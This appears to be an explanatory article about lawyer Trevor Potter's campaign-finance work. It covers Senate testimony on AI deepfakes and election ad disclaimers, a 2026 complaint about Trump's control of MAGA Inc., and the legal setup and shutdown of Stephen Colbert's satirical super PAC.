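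When Senator Jon Ossoff asked about a realistic fake that deliberately attributed made-up statements to a politician, Cohn agreed in principle that the government might regulate it, but he did not know how to write a law that would survive in court. He added that fraud normally requires proof that someone relied on the lie and suffered harm, and that the proposals assumed both.

The witnesses also disagreed about how well deepfakes work. Cohn cited a 2021 study that found a fake video of Senator Elizabeth Warren no more persuasive than media manipulated in other ways. Maya Wiley, a civil rights leader, cited RAND research in which about a third to a half of participants believed deepfakes were real. Both findings can be true, since a deepfake can fool many people without fooling more than an older kind of fake would. Deepfake technology has improved a great deal since this research.

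Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, focused on disclaimers in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Committee on Rules and Administration* (Chilson, 2023). He argued that AI is hard to define and that advertisers already use it to focus cameras, remove background noise, translate scripts and tidy up images. Cautious lawyers would therefore put a disclaimer on every ad, and voters would learn nothing from it. The disclaimers would also take up space in short online ads. He thought that defamation law and the platforms' own rules could deal with the worst cases, and that malicious groups found it harder to spread false content than to make it.

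This was a fair criticism of Potter's written proposal, which at one point covered content "otherwise influenced by the use of AI". In his oral statement he asked for disclaimers only on content that AI had "materially altered or falsified", a standard that would leave out most of Chilson's examples. Klobuchar said at the end of the hearing that the discussion of disclaimers was the most eye-opening part for her.

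A year later, in September 2024, Potter got a version of his first request. The FEC declined to write a new regulation but published an interpretation of the existing law, stating that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a person uses. The interpretation could not extend the ban to super PACs or anonymous individuals, because only Congress can do that.

The Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections in May 2024. One would have banned materially deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates, and another would have required disclaimers on ads substantially made with AI. These two bills roughly matched Potter's second and third proposals. The third bill called for guidelines to help election officials deal with AI. None became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

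### The dispute over the nonpartisan label

The Center describes itself as nonpartisan. Opponents of campaign finance regulation object that the label makes a regulatory agenda sound neutral. The Center nearly always favours more regulation on the main questions in the field, such as whether to limit political spending and how much disclosure to require. It also supported the For the People Act, which passed the House of Representatives in 2021 with no Republican votes.

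The Center has a good answer to the charge that it works for the Democrats. It has brought complaints against groups and politicians on both sides, its Republican founder worked for two Republican presidential candidates, and as a charity it may not support or oppose candidates. Critics are right that it is not neutral about regulation, but it openly campaigns for stronger election laws, so a reader of its work can hardly miss its position.

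### The 2026 complaint against Trump and MAGA Inc.

A complaint from September 2026 shows how the Center works and how little it can achieve without a functioning FEC. It concerns MAGA Inc., a "hybrid" committee that supports Trump and his allies and has two accounts. One account, which is empty, can give money to candidates but must follow the federal contribution limits. The other works like a super PAC. It can take unlimited sums, including from corporations, but can only spend independently of candidates. It held just over $400 million in August, and one company, Foris Dax, had given $35 million.

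In its complaint, the Campaign Legal Center (2026) relied mainly on Trump's own words. In an interview published on 7 August, a reporter described MAGA Inc. as a group controlled by Trump's allies. "Not my allies, I control it," Trump answered. Two weeks later he told reporters that he would spend much of its money on Republican candidates. In the Oval Office on 4 September, he called it "my money that I control". Asked how he decided what to spend, he replied that he sat down and said, "let's do this, let's do that."

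McCain-Feingold forbids federal officeholders, and any organisation they control, to solicit, direct or spend soft money in federal elections. If Trump controls MAGA Inc., the committee was not allowed to raise the $400 million, whoever chose the ads. The Center does not have to prove that MAGA Inc. coordinated with the candidates it helped, because the alleged violation is Trump's control of the money. Saurav Ghosh, who directs the Center's work on federal campaign finance reform, called it a "clear-cut violation" in a statement by the Campaign Legal Center (2026).

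Trump and MAGA Inc. have a right to answer the complaint, but the FEC keeps such answers confidential until it closes a case. Their most obvious defence is that Trump was boasting. He said on 4 September that the committee had "close to a billion dollars", more than twice what it had reported, and that he would be "making contributions" to campaigns, which the account holding the money is not allowed to do. If he got these facts wrong, he may also have exaggerated his own role. The law also allows officeholders to do some fundraising, so his appearances at MAGA Inc. dinners do not prove that he runs it. An investigation could settle whether he does by examining who approved the spending.

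Stronger evidence appeared after the Center filed its complaint. The Department of Homeland Security had been paying for television ads that critics considered political, and the Center's affiliate, Campaign Legal Center Action, won a temporary court order against the broadcasts. *Trump Is Violating Campaign-Finance Law in Plain Sight* (Sellers, 2026) reports that on 6 October Trump announced he had decided to pay for the ads with money he had "raised for MAGA, Inc." This statement is harder to dismiss as a boast because it describes a specific decision about how to use the committee's money.

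Campaign Legal Center Action then asked the court to stop the ads that MAGA Inc. was funding as well. It argued that the ads were still illegal because taxpayers had paid to make them, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Demanding Accountability for President Trump's Illegal MAGA Inc. Spending* (2026). That case concerns the use of public money, so a ruling would not decide whether Trump controls MAGA Inc.

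The committee had been slow to spend, partly because of the Supreme Court's June ruling on party spending (Datoc and Quarshie, 2026, *Supreme Court ruling slows rollout of Trump's gargantuan war chest*). But from early September until late October, MAGA Inc. and its affiliates put more than $240 million into the midterms. On 29 October, five days before the election, Potter and Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic commissioner whom Trump had moved to fire, argued in the *Washington Post* that Trump's control of the money was illegal. According to Sellers's summary of the article, they pointed out that the Supreme Court had allowed unlimited outside spending because it was supposed to be independent of politicians.

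Without a quorum, the FEC could not open an investigation before the vote. The Justice Department can prosecute deliberate violations, but it answers to the president. The Center's one other route is through the courts. If the FEC has not acted within 120 days of a complaint, the complainant can ask a federal court to rule the delay unlawful. The court can give the agency 30 days to act, and if it still does nothing, the complainant can sue the accused directly. For a complaint filed on 14 September, the 120 days end in mid-January 2027. A new quorum would let the FEC take up the case, but it could investigate only if both of Trump's nominees agreed.

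## Legal adviser to Stephen Colbert's super PAC

In 2011 and 2012 Potter was the lawyer for a super PAC that the comedian Stephen Colbert set up to show how campaign finance worked. Colbert hosted *The Colbert Report*, on the cable channel Comedy Central, in the character of a conservative pundit. The committee raised and spent real money, and Potter appeared on the show to explain what the law allowed. In one FEC proceeding, the work put him on the opposite side from his own organisation, the Campaign Legal Center.

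### How super PACs became legal

Super PACs resulted from two court rulings and an FEC advisory opinion in 2010. In January, the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United v. FEC*. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to distribute it during the 2008 primaries, but the law barred corporations from paying for such material. The Court ruled 5–4 for the group, holding that corporations may spend unlimited amounts on independent expenditures, which expressly support or oppose a candidate without cooperation with a candidate or party.

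That ruling dealt with money a corporation spends itself, not with how much a donor could give to a group that pools money for ads. An individual could then give a political committee no more than $5,000 a year. In March, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, the federal appeals court in Washington removed that limit for groups that only spend independently of candidates. The judges reasoned that if independent spending does not corrupt candidates, the gifts that pay for it do not either. Their decision covered gifts from individuals, and that summer the FEC told a group called Commonsense Ten that it could also take unlimited sums from corporations and unions.

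In *Advisory Opinion 2011-11* (2011), its answer to Colbert, the Federal Election Commission said that a super PAC must still register with the agency and report its donors, and may not accept money from foreign nationals, federal contractors or national banks.

### The request to the FEC

Colbert got the idea for a PAC while joking about Republican presidential hopeful Tim Pawlenty's political committee. On 30 March 2011, Potter first advised him on air about setting one up, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stephen Colbert's Civics Lesson* (2014), and came back in April to discuss a super PAC. A super PAC files the same registration form as an ordinary PAC and can attach a letter saying it intends to take unlimited contributions for independent spending.

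The main complication was Colbert's employer, the media company Viacom. It owned the show, whose staff were going to make the committee's ads and prepare its reports. Free goods and services count as contributions, so the committee would normally have to report Viacom's help. But the law exempts the cost of news stories, commentary and editorials, a rule known as the press exemption.

On 13 May Potter and two colleagues at Caplin & Drysdale, Joseph Birkenstock and Matthew Sanderson, asked the FEC three questions:

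- Could Colbert form a committee that made only independent expenditures and accepted unlimited contributions?
- If he discussed the committee on his show, would it have to report Viacom's airtime and related costs as contributions, or would the press exemption cover them?
- If some of Viacom's help did count as a contribution, could the committee still raise money from the public?

Only the question about the press exemption was difficult. To apply the exemption, the FEC asks whether the organisation is a press entity, whether a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls it, and whether it is carrying out a "legitimate press function". The last question depends on whether the material is available to the general public and resembles in form what the organisation usually produces. The FEC had already found that Viacom was a press entity and that no political group controlled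 it, so the argument was about whether it was carrying out a legitimate press function.

Caplin & Drysdale's *Advisory Opinion Request* (2011) asked for a very broad exemption, covering discussion of the committee on the show, ads that the committee would later pay to run on other networks, and the staff time needed to file reports and build a website. The lawyers' main precedent was the case of J.D. Hayworth, a Phoenix radio host who had spent at least a tenth of his airtime on his coming Senate campaign. The FEC had unanimously exempted the station because the programme kept its usual format. The lawyers argued that Colbert's show would also keep its format, and that the committee had to stay in operation to supply it with material. The Hayworth case was good support for exempting the segments on the show, but much weaker support for exempting ads on other networks, and weaker still for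 exempting the administrative work.

The Campaign Legal Center made much the same objection with Democracy 21, another group that favours stricter campaign finance law. Their *Comments on Advisory Opinion Request 2011-11 (Colbert)* (2011) accepted that Colbert could form a super PAC and that the exemption arguably covered his talking about it. But the groups opposed exempting the outside ads and the running costs, writing that the FEC should not be "the straight man at the expense of the law". They were concerned that employers of politicians with television jobs, such as Sarah Palin and Mike Huckabee, could pay for those politicians' PAC ads and administration without disclosing it.

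For Colbert, a broad exemption would only have hidden help that Viacom could already legally give. Palin and Huckabee did not have super PACs, and ordinary PACs may not take corporate contributions. The exemption would have let them take corporate money that the law otherwise prohibited.

Potter recused himself from the Center's consideration of the request, according to a footnote in the comments. The Center repeated this in its public statement, *FEC Urged to Deny Stephen Colbert's Request to Expand 'Press Exemption'*. The Los Angeles Times' *Stephen Colbert makes case before FEC for 'Colbert Super PAC'* described both of his roles on the day of the hearing. Lawyers routinely argue for positions they would not choose themselves, and Potter did not say in either of his later essays about Colbert whether he agreed with the exemption he had requested.

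### The answer of 30 June 2011

The Los Angeles Times expected the commissioners to tie. They had three drafts, two of which would have given Colbert almost everything he wanted. But the day before the hearing, five commissioners from both parties circulated changes to one of the drafts. Potter and Colbert appeared in person, and the discussion and votes took about half an hour. All six commissioners agreed that Colbert could form the committee and raise money from the public, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Minutes of an Open Meeting* (2011). They then approved the full opinion five to one, with the dissent coming from Donald McGahn, the Republican who had written to Potter about McCain's matching funds in 2008.

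| What Viacom paid for | Did the committee have to report it? |
|---|---|
| Discussing the committee on the show, including which candidates it supported or opposed | No |
| Making ads used only in the show's coverage of the committee | No |
| Making ads that the committee also used elsewhere, including on its own website | Yes |
| Preparing the committee's reports and running it | Yes |

The FEC treated the show's segments about the committee as press work because they would have the same staff, channel and time slot as the rest of the show, and Viacom's lawyers would review them in the same way. It made no difference that the segments were satirical. Buying time for an ad on another network counted as campaigning, even if Colbert had already shown the ad to his own viewers.

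Potter had obtained permission for the super PAC but failed to get the broad exemption. In *FEC Upholds Disclosure Rules In Colbert Opinion*, the Center called the decision "a victory for disclosure". The opinion did not limit how much Viacom could give, so the only issue for Colbert was whether Viacom's contributions would be made public.

### Hiding a donor

Colbert named his super PAC Americans for a Better Tomorrow, Tomorrow. Potter was its counsel, and a compliance coordinator from Caplin & Drysdale was its treasurer, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The super PAC had raised $1,023,121.24 by 30 January 2012.

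Potter wrote in *How Stephen Colbert Schooled Americans in Campaign Finance* in 2014 that he and Colbert didn't plan the story, although law students often ask him how they planned it. One conversation led to the next, and Colbert sometimes changed the direction by asking "What if I did…?"

Colbert asked Potter why his super PAC had to name its donors when so many other groups did not. Potter explained that those groups were often 501(c)(4)s, tax-exempt "social welfare" organisations that can take part in politics and generally do not have to name their donors publicly. Colbert said on air that he felt "like an idiot for not having one". In late 2011 he set one up, the Colbert Super PAC SHH Institute.

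Suppose a company called Acme wants to spend $1 million on ads against a senator. If it gives the money directly to the super PAC, the PAC's next FEC report lists Acme, the date and the amount. Viewers can then look up who paid for the ads, although the report may come out after the ads have run.

Acme can instead give the $1 million to the SHH Institute, which passes it to the super PAC. The FEC report then shows $1 million from the SHH Institute. The institute's tax filing may not appear for two years and need not publicly identify Acme. The institute could also buy the ads itself, in which case only its own name would appear. Acme can still tell people privately what it did, so the senator may know whom to thank or resent.

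Colbert asked Potter how this differed from money laundering. In his 2015 essay *Here's what I learned when I helped Stephen Colbert*, Potter answered that money laundering is "both bad and illegal" and that this was "only bad".

### The handover to Jon Stewart

In January 2012 Colbert announced a mock run for "President of the United States of South Carolina". To keep the super PAC officially independent of his campaign, he handed it to Jon Stewart, who hosted *The Daily Show* and was an executive producer of Colbert's programme. The two then discussed the election on air, winking at each other, without technically breaking the rules.

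They could do this because the FEC's definition of coordination is narrow. A candidate's friends and former staff may run a super PAC that supports him. The candidate may talk to them about his campaign as long as they do not discuss particular ad purchases. He may also help them raise money and thank the donors. So Stewart could learn what Colbert wanted by listening to him.

The committee's spending was modest. It raised $1,237,220 in 2011 and 2012, of which about $1.1 million came in gifts of $200 or less, and its largest donor gave $9,600. It spent $79,526 on independent expenditures. The biggest share, $31,530, supported Herman Cain, who had already suspended his campaign for the Republican nomination. Most of the rest opposed Newt Gingrich and Mitt Romney. These figures come from FEC filings that the Sunlight Foundation, a government transparency group, examined for The Philadelphia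 Inquirer's *So, where did Stephen Colbert's super PAC money go?*

The committee spent another $395,194 on operating costs, including $90,051 for Caplin & Drysdale, the largest payment to anyone, and about $44,000 for people who worked on *The Colbert Report*. Sunlight interpreted the payments to Colbert's colleagues as a joke about how easily a campaign could flout the coordination rules. Under the FEC's opinion, however, the committee had to report a contribution from Viacom if the show's staff did the committee's work on Viacom's payroll. The committee avoided this by paying them itself, which may be why it made the payments.

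### Closing the committee

Colbert shut the super PAC down in November 2012, and it transferred its remaining money, about $773,700, to the SHH Institute. Potter explained on air how the money could then be hidden from the public. On 13 December Colbert told viewers that he did not have to disclose where it had gone, according to Mother Jones' *Colbert Super-PAC Donates Its Leftovers* (2012). The same amount had just arrived in a memorial fund for Ham Rove, a ham in glasses that was billed as the super PAC's chief strategist and named to mock Karl Rove.

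The fund gave the money to six charities, several of which helped victims of Hurricane Sandy or injured members of the armed forces. The Campaign Legal Center and the Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks political money, each received $136,852.41 and named a conference room after the ham. The super PAC's money thus went to Potter's law firm as fees and to the organisation he led as a donation.

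Sunlight found that the six gifts came to $803,226.82, almost $30,000 more than the super PAC had given, and guessed that some of the show's staff had donated their consulting fees. The SHH Institute's tax filing did not help trace the money, because it was the short postcard form for very small organisations. Sunlight could follow the money only because the charities had announced the gifts and Colbert had left clues on television, both of which a donor who wanted secrecy would avoid.

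### What viewers learned

The show won a Peabody Award, a major American broadcasting prize, in 2012 for its work on the super PAC. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania then tried to measure whether viewers had learned anything. It interviewed 1,232 adults by telephone between 13 and 23 December 2012, asking how much they thought they knew about super PACs and 501(c)(4)s and testing them with true-or-false statements. About a quarter of the sample watched *The Colbert Report*, according to Mediaite's *Colbert's Audience Knows Way More About Super PACs than Cable News Viewers*.

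Watching Colbert was associated with greater knowledge than using any other source in the study, even after the researchers adjusted for general political knowledge. Newspapers, talk radio and Fox News had smaller positive associations. MSNBC had no clear association, and people who watched CNN or the broadcast networks' evening news knew slightly less than others. The announcement ranked the sources but did not include how many more statements Colbert's viewers got right, so the size of their advantage is unclear.

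The researchers described the result as an effect of the show, but they interviewed people only once, after the election. Someone who already cared about money in politics would have had a good reason to watch Colbert and would probably have scored well anyway. The advantage was confined to campaign finance, according to a *Washington Post* article quoted in Caplin & Drysdale's *The Washington Post Features Trevor Potter's Colbert Report Appearances* (2014). That makes it less likely that his viewers were simply better informed about everything, but they may already have had a particular interest in campaign finance.

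An experiment deals with this problem better because the researcher decides who watches what. *When Parody and Reality Collide* (LaMarre, 2013) compared people who saw Colbert's super PAC routine on his own show with people who saw it on *Morning Joe*, a political talk show. Those who saw it on his own show knew more afterwards and were more supportive of campaign finance reform. The experiment had only 112 participants, so it is modest evidence that the comedy format itself helped. It also cannot show what regular viewers remembered months later.

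The Annenberg study found no direct link between watching the show and opinions about unlimited political money. But *'Colbert' viewers more knowledgeable about campaign finance than tradition news watchers* (Sneed, 2014) reports that people who knew more about these groups were more likely to think such money was bad for politics. The survey cannot show whether knowledge changed their minds or whether opponents of unlimited money had made more effort to learn about it.

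### Potter's case against Citizens United

Potter concluded from the project that the Supreme Court had made two false assumptions in *Citizens United*. It had expected voters to know who was paying for the new ads, but Colbert had shown how a donor could stay anonymous by using a second organisation and a bank transfer. It had also expected the spending to be "totally" or "wholly" independent of candidates, but the FEC prohibited only a narrow range of cooperation with them. In his 2015 essay, Potter gave an example from the 2014 elections, in which party committees had used coded Twitter accounts to pass polling data to outside groups.

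Defenders of the decision argue that an ad urging people to vote against a senator is political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly, and that nobody can reach a large audience without spending money. When a government limits that spending, they say, it also limits how much criticism of its own officials the public hears. The Court's majority added that a candidate who has not arranged an ad has no deal with the people who paid for it, so the risk of corruption is too small to justify a ban. Defenders also think it unfair to favour media companies. Under the press exemption, Viacom could pay for Colbert to attack candidates every week, whereas before 2010 a small nonprofit corporation could break the law by distributing a film about a candidate.

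Much of what Potter and Colbert exposed does not weaken this argument. The same decision upheld disclosure requirements by eight votes to one, so Congress could make 501(c)(4)s name the donors behind their political spending. Potter's complaint about independence is more damaging, because the majority's view of corruption depends on the groups being independent. If a candidate's former staff run the group and he thanks its donors in person, he has good reason to feel indebted to them. A broader definition of coordination would answer much of this complaint without limiting groups that are independent, but the FEC would need four votes to adopt one.
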